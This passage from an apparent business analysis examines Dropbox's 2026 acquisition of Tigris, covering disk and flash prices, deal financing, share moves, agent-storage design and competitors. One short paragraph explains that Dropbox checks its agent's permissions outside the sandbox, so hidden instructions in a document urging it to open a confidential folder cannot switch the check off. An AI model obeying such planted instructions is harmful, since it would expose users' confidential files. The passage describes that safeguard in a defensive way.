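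Individual buyers also paid more. Kretzschmar (2026), in *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad*, found that the Black Friday price of the same 20-terabyte disk at the same shop rose from $249.99 ($12.50 a terabyte) in November 2024 to $549.99 ($27.50 a terabyte) two years later. Manufacturers seal helium inside large disks to reduce drag on the platters, and Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, warned that disruptions to helium supplies from the Middle East could push prices higher still.

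Seagate, one of the three companies that make hard disks, has profited greatly from the shortage. In the quarter that ended on 2 October 2026, its revenue rose 61% to $4.23 billion, while its cost of goods sold rose only 13%. Its gross margin rose from 39.4% to 57.3% in a year, 鲍 reported in *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

A new customer may not be able to get more disks even if it can pay for them. Dave Mosley, Seagate's chief executive, told investors that long-term agreements already covered most of its supply of large data center disks through 2028, and that some cloud companies had signed agreements running to 2030. According to 鲍's *希捷电话会*, an account of the same quarter's earnings call, Seagate also had buyers for anything it made beyond its plans.

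Seagate expects to increase the total capacity it ships by about 25% a year by fitting more data on each disk rather than making more disks. It plans to spend 4% to 6% of revenue on equipment. Its newest model holds 44 terabytes, and two cloud companies are starting to use it. Limiting production suits Seagate's shareholders, because disk makers have often built too many factories in good years and then had to cut prices. But 25% growth in a main supplier's output does little to help a storage service whose data doubles every year.

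Toshiba plans to spend about 60 billion yen ($380 million) on its plant in the Philippines and to double its 2025 production capacity for data center disks within fiscal 2027, according to *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres* (2026) in the electronics trade publication Evertiq. Mosley responded that adding meaningful capacity takes a great deal of research and investment. He has an interest in saying so, but even if Toshiba keeps to its schedule, most of the extra disks will arrive too late for anyone who needs them in early 2027.

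### Flash prices turn

Flash storage, the memory chips inside solid-state drives (SSDs), has no moving parts and handles scattered reads far better than hard disks, but it is far more expensive. By August 2026 a 30-terabyte SSD for data centers cost $22,600, or about $750 a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. If the ratio in that headline compares equal capacities, hard disks cost about $40 a terabyte.

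When a language model reads a long text, it stores intermediate results in a KV cache. Keeping the cache on fast storage, such as flash, lets the model return to the text later without rereading it, which is useful for agents that stop and resume. The market research firm TrendForce attributed the growth in flash sales in the third quarter of 2026 mainly to KV caches and the databases that models search for information. The five largest listed flash manufacturers took in $86.3 billion, 25.2% more than in the previous quarter, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026), a Chinese news report.

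The boom in flash prices was already weakening when Dropbox bought Tigris. In early October, TrendForce expected contract prices to rise 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). On 5 November, the day Dropbox announced the deal, Han's *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (2026) reported that suppliers thought prices could go no higher after about 18 months of increases. Two weeks later, TrendForce had cut its forecast to 8% to 13%, and spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had fallen more than 20%.

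TrendForce now expects contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027 and to keep falling after that, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027* (2026). Manufacturers are expanding, and flash supply should grow 25% to 30% that year. American cloud companies have raised their orders, but Chinese ones have cut theirs by more, because they have too few GPUs and too much unused stock.

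Some buyers will not benefit immediately, because long-term agreements already cover half of the flash that manufacturers will supply in 2027. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that flash and DRAM, the working memory of computers, would account for 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. With total capital spending rising by half, memory spending would more than double in 2027. The flash part of that estimate already looks too high.

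### What dearer hardware means for a storage service

Disks make up a smaller part of a storage service's costs than the shortage might suggest. Seagate's quarterly revenue divided by the 220 exabytes it shipped is about $19 a terabyte, which slightly overstates its disk prices because the company has some other revenue. With erasure coding that uses 1.5 bytes of disk for each byte of data, a service buying at that price would spend about $29 on disks for every terabyte its customers store. Tigris charges $20 a month per terabyte stored, which would cover the cost of the disks in about six weeks. If disks cost $40 a terabyte, it would take three months.

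Disks last for years, so even a doubling of their price adds only modestly to the cost of each month's storage. A service also pays for servers, electricity, buildings, network connections and engineers, and it has to buy capacity before customers arrive to fill it. Backblaze, which charges about a third as much as Tigris, has less room to absorb increases. On 1 May 2026 it raised the price of B2 by 16%, from $6 to $6.95 a terabyte. Backblaze attributed the increase to investment in capacity, performance and new features. It didn't mention disk prices, which had probably contributed.

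Storing a terabyte of customers' data entirely on SSDs, with the same erasure coding, would take about $1,130 worth of drives, or more than four and a half years of Tigris's storage revenue for that terabyte. A service that charges Tigris's prices can therefore use flash for metadata and frequently read objects, but has to keep most of its data on hard disks.

The difference grows with the size of the customer. At Seagate's average price, the 60 petabytes of disks that a 40-petabyte customer needs in one region would cost about $1.2 million. The same capacity in SSDs would cost about $45 million at the August price. The customer would pay $800,000 a month at Tigris's list price, so a storage service could afford the disks. But a service without a supply agreement might have trouble finding the roughly 1,400 of Seagate's newest disks it would need, and a competitor with an agreement could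 sign the customer first.

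## The agreement, its price and its completion, November 2026

Dropbox and Tigris signed their agreement on Tuesday 3 November 2026. According to secwatch.observer, Dropbox filed the news with the securities regulator at 9:05 a.m. New York time on Thursday 5 November, before the stock market opened. It published its third-quarter results that afternoon, after the market closed. Dropbox expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year. The press release service WebWire carried its completion announcement on 26 November, but the announcement doesn't give the closing date or a final price. The deal closed at most 23 days after signing, so no regulator can have delayed it for long.

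### What Dropbox agreed to pay

Dropbox agreed to buy all of Tigris's equity for about $350 million in cash, subject to customary adjustments. These usually correct for what a company owns and owes on the day it changes hands. For example, if the two sides had assumed that Tigris would have $15 million in the bank and it had only $12 million, Dropbox would pay $3 million less. The final price therefore probably differs slightly from $350 million.

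The purchase may also cost Dropbox more than the price of the shares. Buyers of start-ups often pay founders and engineers extra to stay, in cash or stock paid out over several years. Neither secwatch.observer's summary of the filing nor Tariq's letter to customers mentions such payments, but companies often leave them out of a first announcement. Dropbox's next annual report, due in early 2027, should give more detail. It may also show how much of the price Dropbox assigned to Tigris's technology and customers, and how much to goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer can't assign to specific assets.

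### Where the money came from

Dropbox could pay from its own resources. It had $1.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, generated about $250 million more in the third quarter, and had an unused $400 million line of credit.

On 10 November, days after announcing the deal, Dropbox set the terms of $1.1 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lenders can exchange for shares. The lenders accept a low interest rate of 1.25% because they can profit if the share price rises above about $40.73 before the notes fall due in December 2031. EconoTimes' *Dropbox Prices $1.1 Billion Notes to Repay at Least $750 Million* (2026) reports proceeds of about $1,082 million after costs. Dropbox planned to spend about $103 million on hedges and $175 million on its own shares, leaving about $804 million to put toward its existing loan.

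The notes made the purchase of Tigris easier to afford, although they did not pay for it directly. Dropbox will pay $13.75 million a year in interest on them. The loan's interest rate is 3.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate, so the $750 million that Dropbox promised to repay was costing at least $28 million a year.

### The third-quarter results

Dropbox's third-quarter revenue was $637.3 million, up 0.5% from a year earlier. Excluding FormSwift, the forms service that Dropbox is closing, revenue rose 1%. Dropbox also gained about 60,000 paying users outside FormSwift, the fourth quarterly increase in a row, according to Kearing (2026) in *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.15 EPS*.

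Profit beat analysts' forecasts by more than revenue did. StockStory's *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) exceeds Q3 2026 expectations* (2026) gives adjusted operating income of $268.8 million, against a forecast of $242.5 million. Revenue was only $7.5 million above forecast, so roughly $19 million of the $26 million difference came from lower costs than analysts had expected. The operating margin was 27.5%, or 42.2% after adjustments that exclude items such as stock-based pay.

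Dropbox also had early results from adding AI features to its main product. Nearly 90% of users who received the new version preferred it, and more than 20% of eligible teams had used the AI credits included in their plans. The company plans to sell extra credits to teams that run out. These numbers are encouraging for a new feature, but teams that use their included credits may never buy more.

Dropbox raised its revenue forecast for 2026 to between $2.528 billion and $2.531 billion, just above the 2025 figure. In August it had expected a slight fall. For 2027 it forecast roughly flat revenue, excluding Tigris, because FormSwift's revenue would disappear, exchange rates would help less, and new products would take time to grow. It expected its operating margin to rise by about 1.5 percentage points. It was also cutting about 9% of its workforce and planned to reinvest some of its savings.

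Management hoped to combine Tigris's developer customers with Dropbox's infrastructure and sales staff, but had not yet given investors detailed financial expectations for Tigris. One percent growth at Dropbox is about $25 million a year, so even modest revenue from Tigris could turn a flat 2027 into a year of reported growth. Investors will therefore need to see revenue with and without Tigris.

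The amount Dropbox will spend on equipment is also unknown, but this is perhaps less worrying than the disk shortage suggests, because a few months of storage fees can cover the cost of the disks. Storing even an exabyte of customers' data in one region would require only $29 million to $60 million of disks at recent prices, and Dropbox would not have to buy them all at once. Over the next few years, Dropbox will probably spend much less on disks for Tigris than it spent to buy the company.

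### The price in proportion

Losing the full $350 million price would hurt Dropbox's finances but not endanger the company. Free cash flow in the third quarter was about $252 million, or 39.5% of revenue. At that rate, Dropbox generates enough cash to cover the price in around 18 weeks. The price was also 4.5% of Dropbox's $7.85 billion market value and a fifth of what the company spent buying back its own shares in 2025.

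The price was 14 times the $25 million that Tigris had raised 13 months earlier. That money bought only part of the company, so the investors' return was a smaller multiple. Tigris did not publish its valuation in that round. If the investors received a fifth of the company, for example, they valued the whole company at $125 million, and Dropbox paid 2.8 times that.

Tigris's price falls between what other buyers agreed to pay for two companies that manage data for AI applications, and is nearer the lower price. In May 2025 the data company Databricks agreed to buy Neon for about $1 billion. Neon runs databases that developers can copy almost instantly, much as Tigris's customers can fork a bucket, and Databricks said that AI agents were creating over 80% of Neon's databases. A month later Databricks' rival Snowflake agreed to buy Crunchy Data, another database company, for about $250 million.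 Neither purchase is a close match, because customers usually find it harder to move a database than a bucket of files, which makes a database company's revenue more secure.

### How much revenue would justify it?

Investors often compare the prices of technology companies by dividing each price by the company's yearly revenue. Tigris never published its revenue, so outsiders can't calculate this multiple. They can only calculate how much revenue a given multiple would imply.

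Dropbox itself is valued at about $10 billion, or four times its yearly revenue, counting its market value plus its debts at the end of June, minus its cash. Fast-growing companies usually sell for higher multiples. The last column of the table shows how much data Tigris's customers would have to store, at the list price of $20 a terabyte per month, to produce the revenue.

| Price as a multiple of revenue | Tigris's yearly revenue ($ million) | Data stored at list price (petabytes) |
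|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.5 | 365 |
| 10 | 35 | 146 |
| 20 | 17.5 | 73 |
| 50 | 7 | 29 |

The amounts of data are rough, because request charges would reduce them and discounts for large customers would increase them.

The top row is hard to believe. Tigris would have been storing more than half as much data as Dropbox had in 2016, when Dropbox was one of the largest storage operators in the world. The disks alone would have cost about $10 million at Seagate's recent average price, a large share of the money Tigris had raised a year before. Dropbox therefore very probably paid a higher multiple for Tigris than investors pay for Dropbox. This is normal when a company with flat revenue buys a growing one, but it means most of the price was for revenue Tigris had yet to earn.

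### What happened to the shares

| November 2026 | Share price | News that investors had just received |
|---|---|---|
| 5, close of trading | $35.76 | Tigris purchase and new AI features |
| 5, after the close | $36.62 | Third-quarter results |
| 6 | $34.66 | Outlook for 2027 |
| 9, close of trading | $32.58 | Plan to sell convertible notes |
| 20, close of trading | $33.91 | |

The best evidence of how investors viewed the deal is the trading on 5 November, after Dropbox had announced the deal but before it reported its results. The shares closed at $35.76, near their average of $35.29 over 50 trading days. They may have risen or fallen modestly that day, but there is no sign of a dramatic reaction. Investors may also have been responding to other news in the same filing, which reported that Dropbox had given new AI features to more than 70,000 teams.

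The shares rose 2.4% immediately after the results, then fell on Friday to 3.1% below Thursday's close. Investors had known about Tigris for a full day by then, so the forecast of another flat year is a more likely reason for the fall than the acquisition, though the lack of financial detail about Tigris may have contributed.

The shares fell another 6% on Monday 9 November, the day Dropbox proposed the convertible notes. Such sales often lower a company's share price because many buyers of the notes short-sell the shares to limit their risk. Earnings Feed's *DBX* shows that the price had recovered part of the loss by 20 November.

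The fall was also too large for the purchase price alone to explain. Dropbox had about 226 million shares, so it paid the equivalent of about $1.55 per Dropbox share for Tigris. Between Thursday's and Monday's closes the share price fell by $3.18, about twice that. Even if investors had decided that Tigris was worthless, that would have justified a fall of only $1.55, unless they also expected Dropbox to waste much more money on the new business.

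Analysts' published ratings add little, because most came before the announcement. Stephens, an investment bank, began covering Dropbox on the day of the signing, with a neutral rating and a price target of $39, according to Griffin's *Dropbox (NASDAQ:DBX) Stock Rated Equal Weight in New Coverage at Stephens* (2026). Citi had cut its rating to "sell" in September, with a target of $29. The shares fell almost 5% that day, which StockStory's *Why Dropbox (DBX) Shares Are Sliding Today* (2026) attributes partly to rising interest rates. Analysts therefore disagreed about Dropbox before they knew about Tigris. After the results, they still expected, on average, flat revenue over the next 12 months.

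### More of its own shares instead

Dropbox's shareholders could reasonably have preferred another $350 million of buybacks. At a market value of $7.85 billion, that would have bought about 4.5% of the company. Each remaining share would then have had a claim on about 4.7% more free cash flow, even if Dropbox won no new customers.

To do as well for shareholders, Tigris would have to add roughly $43 million a year to Dropbox's free cash flow, or about 4.7% of the 2025 total of $931 million. At a 20% free cash flow margin, Tigris would need about $217 million in revenue. Its customers would have to store about 900 petabytes at list price to produce that revenue, one and a half times as much as Dropbox held in 2016. Tigris would need less data if it could match Dropbox's 39.5% margin, but that would be difficult for a business that has to keep buying disks to grow.

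One argument for buying Tigris rather than more of Dropbox's own shares is that the gain from a buyback depends on the old business continuing to produce cash. Dropbox spent $1.7 billion on its own shares in 2025, and its revenue still fell. If people gradually stop paying for synced folders, a larger share of that business will be worth less each year, whereas a successful storage service could keep growing. In the quarterly results, Alkarmi described the deal as "opening a new avenue for growth."

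Dropbox also didn't have to give up share buybacks to make the purchase. It announced in September 2025 that it had authorised another $1.5 billion of them (Dropbox, 2025), and its board approved more in June 2026. Within a week of announcing the purchase, the company set aside $175 million from the convertible notes for more buybacks. Because Dropbox already buys so many of its own shares, it has good reason to put some money into something else.

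A buyback would almost certainly have produced a better return than the acquisition for the first few years. The acquisition makes financial sense only if Tigris can grow to many times its present size, and Dropbox had not told investors how large it expected the business to become.

### Building the service in-house

Dropbox could also have spent the money on its own engineers. If each costs $400,000 a year, $350 million would pay for 175 of them for five years. A handful of engineers built most of Magic Pocket. Dropbox would not have had to write all the missing software, since open-source systems such as Ceph already accept S3 requests. If Dropbox wanted only Tigris's code, $350 million was a very high price.

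But Dropbox would have needed time as well as code. Magic Pocket began running in early 2015, about a year and a half after work on it started, and it had only one customer, whose needs the engineers knew well. A public service also needs support staff and a record that persuades other companies to trust it with their data. Tigris had been selling object storage since early 2024 and had customers such as fal and Railway. An internal team starting in November 2026 might not have reached the same point until 2028 or 2029.

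It was also an awkward time to start. IT-Times' *Dropbox im Fokus* (2026) reports that Dropbox announced the 9% job cuts and the unexpected departure of its chief technology officer in late October, about a week before the signing. The company could have hired storage engineers while cutting other jobs, but assembling a new team would have been harder than buying one that already worked together.

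The strongest reason to buy Tigris is therefore to gain its staff and customers, but Dropbox can't be sure of keeping either. Engineers can resign, so the unknown retention terms matter. Customers can leave more easily than most cloud companies' customers can, because Tigris accepts requests written for S3 and charges nothing to take data out. On the day of the announcement, Tariq promised customers the same product, prices, team and support contacts, and Dropbox has a strong financial reason to keep that promise.

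## DBX Agent Cloud and the case for and against it

DBX Agent Cloud starts with the S3-compatible object storage that Tigris already sells. Companies and developers can buy it without a Dropbox subscription, according to secwatch.observer. Dropbox plans to add a filesystem interface and content processing, which turns documents, images, audio and video into forms AI models can take as input.

As of early December 2026, Dropbox had published no prices or launch dates for the two later products, and no separate price list for DBX Agent Cloud. Developers who wanted the storage could open a Tigris account and pay Tigris's usual prices. The service handles over 90% of S3's request format, according to Tigris Data's *Storage for Any Cloud*. That should cover put, get and the other common requests, but a company that relies on a rarer one should test it before moving.

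### Making a bucket work like a folder

Tigris already has a filesystem interface, tigrisfs, which Tigris Data's *Tigris Blog* presents as a bridge between local and cloud storage. Agentuity uses it in the cloud it built for running AI agents. Each agent gets a "/data" folder that looks like part of a local disk but stores its files in Tigris, according to a Tigris Data case study. Dropbox has not explained how its planned interface will differ from tigrisfs, but any filesystem built on object storage has to solve the same problems.

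Suppose an agent is tidying a company's contracts folder of 20,000 files. To list them through S3, it has to request a thousand keys at a time, and each request starts where the last one ended. At 50 milliseconds each, the 20 requests take a second. Programs written for a laptop list folders constantly and are designed for near-instant results, so a filesystem needs a directory index, a database that records what each folder contains.

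The index can also make renaming fast. If the contracts folder is number 12, each file's record needs only that number and the file's own name. To rename the folder to "signed contracts", the filesystem changes only the record that links 12 to the old name.

This causes trouble for anyone using the same bucket through S3, where every key still begins with "contracts/". Tariq describes the planned product as an interface to the data in Tigris, so the product and S3 will probably have to show the same names. Tigris could change 20,000 keys without copying any files, because it keeps names in FoundationDB and most files' bytes elsewhere. But FoundationDB limits each transaction to five seconds and 10 megabytes of changes. A folder with a million files would need many transactions, and another program might see it half renamed.

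Reads are easier to speed up. A program on the agent's machine can save each file it fetches, so the next read of that file comes from the local disk. The program then has to detect when a saved copy is out of date. It can check with the storage service before each read, which takes a trip across the network, or reuse the copy for a few seconds without checking and risk giving the agent an old version.

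Saving files involves a similar choice. If the program waits for each upload to finish, an agent that saves 500 short notes at 20 milliseconds each waits 10 seconds. If the program uploads the notes later, the agent can carry on immediately, but until then the notes exist only on the agent's machine. Developers often run agents on machines that they delete after the task, so any notes not uploaded by then can be lost.

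The service can handle small edits to large files by dividing each file into blocks, as Dropbox does with synced files. An agent that corrects one address in a 2-gigabyte database file would upload a single 4-megabyte block, and the service would write a new list of the file's 500 blocks. When another program uses a get request to fetch the whole file, the service has to join the blocks as it sends them.

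Two agents may also edit the same file. Suppose both open version 7 of "prices.csv" and the first saves its changes as version 8. If the filesystem makes each save conditional on the file still being at version 7, the second agent's save fails. Ordinary programs are rarely written to handle this failure, so the filesystem might keep the second agent's work under another name. Dropbox has long done this when people edit a synced file at the same time, by creating a "conflicted copy". Unlike most programs, an AI agent can read version 8 and make its change again.

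Alternatively, the filesystem can lock the file so that only one agent can change it at a time. Locks have to expire, or an agent that crashed would block all the others. But an agent that had only stalled might resume after its lock expires and overwrite another agent's work. To prevent this, the service can give each new lock a higher number and reject any save that has an old number, much as Magic Pocket uses generation numbers to detect out-of-date disks.

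Both methods need one place that always has the current version. A global Tigris bucket is therefore a poor choice for files that agents share, because its regions can briefly hold different versions of a file. Tigris Data suggests giving each agent its own fork of the bucket, which prevents conflicts while the agents work, but someone still has to combine the results.

### From a scanned contract to an answer

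A scanned 40-page lease is an example of a file that needs content processing. It contains pictures of pages, so a program that searches it for the word "tenant" finds nothing.

When the lease arrives, the service can start a job that straightens each page and recognizes its characters. The job also has to put columns in the right order, keep the figures in a table with their headings, and record where each line appeared on the page. At 3,000 characters a page, the lease becomes 120 kilobytes of text, or about 30,000 tokens.

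The job then divides the text into passages, perhaps 100 of about 300 tokens each. A small AI model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. If each embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the 100 embeddings take up about 410 kilobytes, more than three times as much as the text. When Dropbox completed the purchase, it said embeddings were among the kinds of data it wanted to store.

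An employee can now ask whether the tenant may leave early. The company's application turns the question into an embedding too and looks for the closest matches. It may find a clause on "termination before expiry", even though it contains neither "leave" nor "early". The application sends the clause and its page number to a language model, so that the employee can check the model's answer against the scan. This is useful because character recognition can misread a faint "$1,500" as "$7,500".

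Many models can read page images directly, which may be simpler for a single lease. But if a company has 10,000 leases of this length, showing a model all 400,000 pages for every question would be slow and expensive.

Video needs more selection because an hour at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, most of them almost identical to the one before. The speech in that hour might come to 9,000 words, or about 13,500 tokens. If the job also saves one frame every five seconds, and each image takes 1,000 tokens, the frames come to 720,000 tokens, more than 50 times as many as the transcript. A more careful job would save a frame only when the scene changes, and would timestamp each frame and sentence so that the model can match speech to what was on the screen.

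Developers can already build all this themselves, but a storage service has the advantage of detecting when a file changes. If someone deletes the lease, the service can also delete its text and embeddings. Until then, it can restrict them to people allowed to open the original.

Dropbox already has some relevant technology from Mobius Labs, which it bought in 2025 to improve Dash. Mobius co-founder Appu Shaji wrote at the time that the technology would also help agents interpret audio and video and act on what they found (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dropbox has not announced whether it will use it in DBX Agent Cloud.

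### The agent inside Dropbox

On the day it announced DBX Agent Cloud, Dropbox introduced an agent for its existing subscribers. The name DBX Agent Cloud makes the two easy to confuse. Dropbox runs the subscriber agent, while DBX Agent Cloud lets developers store data for agents they build themselves. According to Qureshi (2026) in *This Dropbox AI Upgrade Will Change How You Work with Files*, the subscriber agent searches and summarizes folders, edits PDFs, transcribes recordings and drafts documents from existing material.

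A user might ask the agent to sort a folder of campaign photos. The agent finds the files, proposes a plan, and waits for the user's approval before moving or renaming anything. Afterwards the user can see what it did and undo supported changes. Users can also switch between AI models partway through a task without opening an account with each model's maker.

Dropbox quotes customers who saved time this way. Brent Stickels, who co-founded a creative agency, had the agent reorganize about 100 files in two or three minutes, compared with 15 to 20 minutes by hand. Another customer had it sort 1,200 badly named images in about 10 minutes. Dropbox chose these examples, so they are probably among the better results.

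The agent grew out of two engineers' side projects, according to *How two engineer side projects became the agent taking action inside Dropbox* (Horn, 2026). Horn had connected an agent to his Dropbox files to design a 3D-printed city for his son, and his colleague Rich Chan was using one to turn receipts into expense reports. The finished agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Dropbox's servers that contains the software it needs.

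Dropbox checks the agent's permissions from outside the sandbox, so the agent can't switch the check off. This holds even if the agent tries to follow hidden instructions in a document telling it to open a confidential folder. The agent could still do harm with files that the user is allowed to change, which is one reason for the approval step and the undo feature.

More than 70,000 teams had received the new features by 5 November. The first release is in English only, for eligible teams on the Standard and Advanced plans in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Dropbox plans a wider release in 2027.

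Horn's first prototype used rclone, a tool that lets an agent work with online files as if they were on its own machine. Dropbox now wants to sell developers something similar, so its engineers have at least used this kind of product.

### Tariq's promises to Tigris customers

In his letter of 5 November, Tariq told customers that the product, S3-compatible requests, prices and team would stay the same, with no egress fees. He gave no end date for these promises, and he made them in a blog post, which is much weaker protection than a contract. A customer's enforceable rights depend mainly on its agreement with Tigris Data, or with a reseller if it bought through one. A company that could not absorb a price rise should ask for a fixed price and a fixed period in writing. Dropbox did not repeat the promises in its completion notice three weeks later, though the notice was only a few sentences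 long.

Tariq also wrote that Tigris "is a storage layer, and it will remain one." He was reassuring customers such as Fly.io, Railway and fal, which sell computing and might look for another supplier if Tigris started to compete with them.

Renting out GPUs would clearly break this promise, but it is less clear whether content processing would. Transcribing videos and reading scans requires running models, and fal's business is already running models for other developers. Tariq treats processing as an extension of storage, but his customers may come to disagree if Dropbox keeps adding models.

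### A supplier with no GPUs to rent

Tariq's case for Tigris is that it is independent of any computing provider. He argues that developers move their computing between providers, so they need storage that stays the same wherever they go. Amazon's egress fees give S3 customers a reason to rent its machines too, but Dropbox does not rent out machines, so it loses nothing when a Tigris customer moves to a cheaper GPU provider.

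Backblaze can make the same argument, and it charges about a third as much for storage. Independence is also worth little to a company that expects to stay with one cloud for years. Tigris's best answer is that it also copies data to the region where the GPUs are and can fork a whole bucket for an agent, which customers may pay extra for.

Dropbox's ownership may also help. A company choosing where to keep its only copy of valuable data has good reason to worry that a start-up will run out of money. Dropbox is profitable and has stored other people's files since 2007.

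### Disks for the next large customer

Tariq said Dropbox's experience would help Tigris support larger workloads, Kelly reported. Dropbox's money and buying power may help more. A year before the sale, Tigris had raised $25 million, which was enough to buy disks for a few large customers but not enough to give it much influence with manufacturers during a shortage.

Dropbox has more than 650,000 disks in its storage machines. If it replaces a fifth of them each year, it buys about 130,000 disks annually. A new customer with 40 petabytes would need about 1,900 disks of 32 terabytes in each region that holds its data, or about 1.4% of those yearly purchases. A manufacturer has more reason to find 1,900 extra disks for Dropbox than for a start-up.

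The benefit is probably greatest in the United States, where Dropbox's main storage sites are. Tigris also has regions in cities such as Frankfurt and Singapore. Dropbox can buy disks for those regions, but it would still need data center space there.

Neither company has announced whether Tigris will store its data on Magic Pocket. Doing so would be a natural way to reduce costs, because Tigris keeps its metadata separate from its block store and could replace the block store alone. Moving customers' data while they are using it would take great care, but Dropbox has done that before on a much larger scale.

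### Whose demand is growing?

Tariq says AI is driving demand for storage "at a scale this industry has not seen before." He had an interest in saying so, because he was announcing the sale of his company, but the disk market supports his claim. Seagate has already committed most of its large data center disks through 2028.

This shows high demand for storage, but not that customers want to rent it from Dropbox. Much of the demand comes from the large cloud companies, which compete with Tigris for both customers and disks.

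Developer platforms are better evidence of demand for Tigris's kind of product. In July 2026 Prisma added S3-compatible storage to every project on its service. Sundarani (2026), in *Your AI Agent Needs File Storage. Now It Can Get Its Own*, reports that an agent can set up its own storage there with two requests. As agents start creating buckets by themselves, fewer people will compare storage companies, because the platform will already have chosen one.

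That could help Tigris, which already supplies Railway. But a platform can switch suppliers without most of its users noticing, and a few such decisions could determine how fast Tigris grows.

Falling revenue gives Dropbox its own reason to look for growth. Jim Lundy, an analyst at Aragon Research, attributed the decline mainly to a saturated core market. In *Dropbox Navigates the Content Intelligence Race*, he also saw mounting pressure on storage companies to sell AI services. His argument supports the case for the agent inside Dropbox more directly than the case for DBX Agent Cloud, because it concerns what a company like Dropbox can do with its subscribers' documents. Plain object storage doesn't do anything with documents until Dropbox adds content processing.

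### Amazon already sells much of this

Amazon has S3 Files for agents that need folders and S3 Vectors for searching embeddings. Amazon is far larger than Dropbox, and many developers already have an account with it. By the time Dropbox releases its filesystem interface, developers may have been using Amazon's for a year or more.

Still, an agent running on CoreWeave's machines generally incurs egress fees when it reads files from S3, with or without a filesystem on top. Amazon could remove the fees for everyone, but it would lose income from the many customers who would have paid them. It has little reason to do this while Tigris is small. Private discounts for the largest customers would cost Amazon less and be harder for Tigris to counter.

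Cloudflare may be the more immediate problem. It charges no egress fees, costs less than Tigris and has a large network of its own. Tigris was much faster with very small files in its own benchmark, and agents mostly create small files. Cloudflare could narrow that gap with better software.

### Low margins on plain storage

Dropbox's operating margin was 26.1% in the second quarter of 2026, according to StockStory. Subscriptions suit Dropbox because people pay for a whole plan even if they use a tenth of the space. Object storage customers pay only for the space they use and can compare prices by the gigabyte. If competition forced Tigris to match Backblaze's price, its storage revenue would fall by about 65%.

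Free egress adds to the risk. If Tigris paid $1 to send a terabyte over its network, serving a customer who read all its data ten times a month would cost half the $20 per terabyte that Tigris charges for storage. Customers who train models on images and video could easily read that much.

The two planned products are the obvious way for Dropbox to earn more. Amazon charges about 13 times its standard storage rate for the fast storage behind S3 Files, so some customers will evidently pay for the convenience of folders. Dropbox could charge for content processing separately from storage, by the page or by the minute of video.

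However, other companies also sell these services, and developers can run free software to read scans and transcribe speech. Dropbox would have to do the work better than its customers could, or save them enough trouble to justify the price. No one outside the company can estimate the profit until Dropbox publishes its prices.

### Customers unlike Dropbox's own

Few of Dropbox's subscribers need to store model weights, and its sales staff have little experience selling to people who do. Developers tend to choose storage by reading the documentation and running tests, so keeping Tigris's team and support channels unchanged is sensible as well as reassuring.

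Dropbox has experience as this kind of customer. After moving users' files to Magic Pocket, it kept using S3 for crash reports, test logs and other internal data. Xing (2022) writes in *Everything in its write place* that the worst problem was the cost of S3 requests, because some programs wrote many objects that hardly anyone read. Developers whose AI agents write thousands of small files could have the same problem.

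Content processing may also connect the two businesses. Dropbox's own agent needs software to read contracts and transcribe recordings for subscribers. If Dropbox can also sell that software to developers, it can spread the development cost over both groups. This is a better reason for one company to own both businesses than the fact that both store files, but it depends on a product Dropbox has not yet released.

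Developers may worry that Dropbox will lose interest, as it did in FormSwift and in selling Dash separately. Tennenbaum has already made further investment depend on demand and returns. But an independent Tigris could have failed too, and would have needed continued funding from investors.

### Could Dropbox raise Tigris's prices?

Dropbox has a reason to raise prices if disks stay expensive or the new business disappoints. Backblaze raised its storage price by 16% in May 2026. The same increase at Tigris would add $128,000 a month to the bill of a customer storing 40 petabytes at list price.

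The customer could leave. Copying 40 petabytes to a rival at 100 gigabits per second would take 37 days, during which the customer would pay Tigris for all the data and the rival for the part already copied, on average half. If the rival charged Tigris's old price, its bill for those 37 days would be about $490,000, which the customer would recover in roughly four months by avoiding the increase. Dropbox therefore can't raise the price of plain storage very far without losing its largest customers.

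It would have more freedom to raise prices on features that don't exist in the S3 format. A customer can copy its objects to another provider with ordinary get and put requests, but that provider may have no equivalent of Tigris's forks, snapshots or filesystem interface. A company whose agents create thousands of forks a day would have to redesign its software before it could leave, and might accept a price increase much larger than 16% to avoid doing so.
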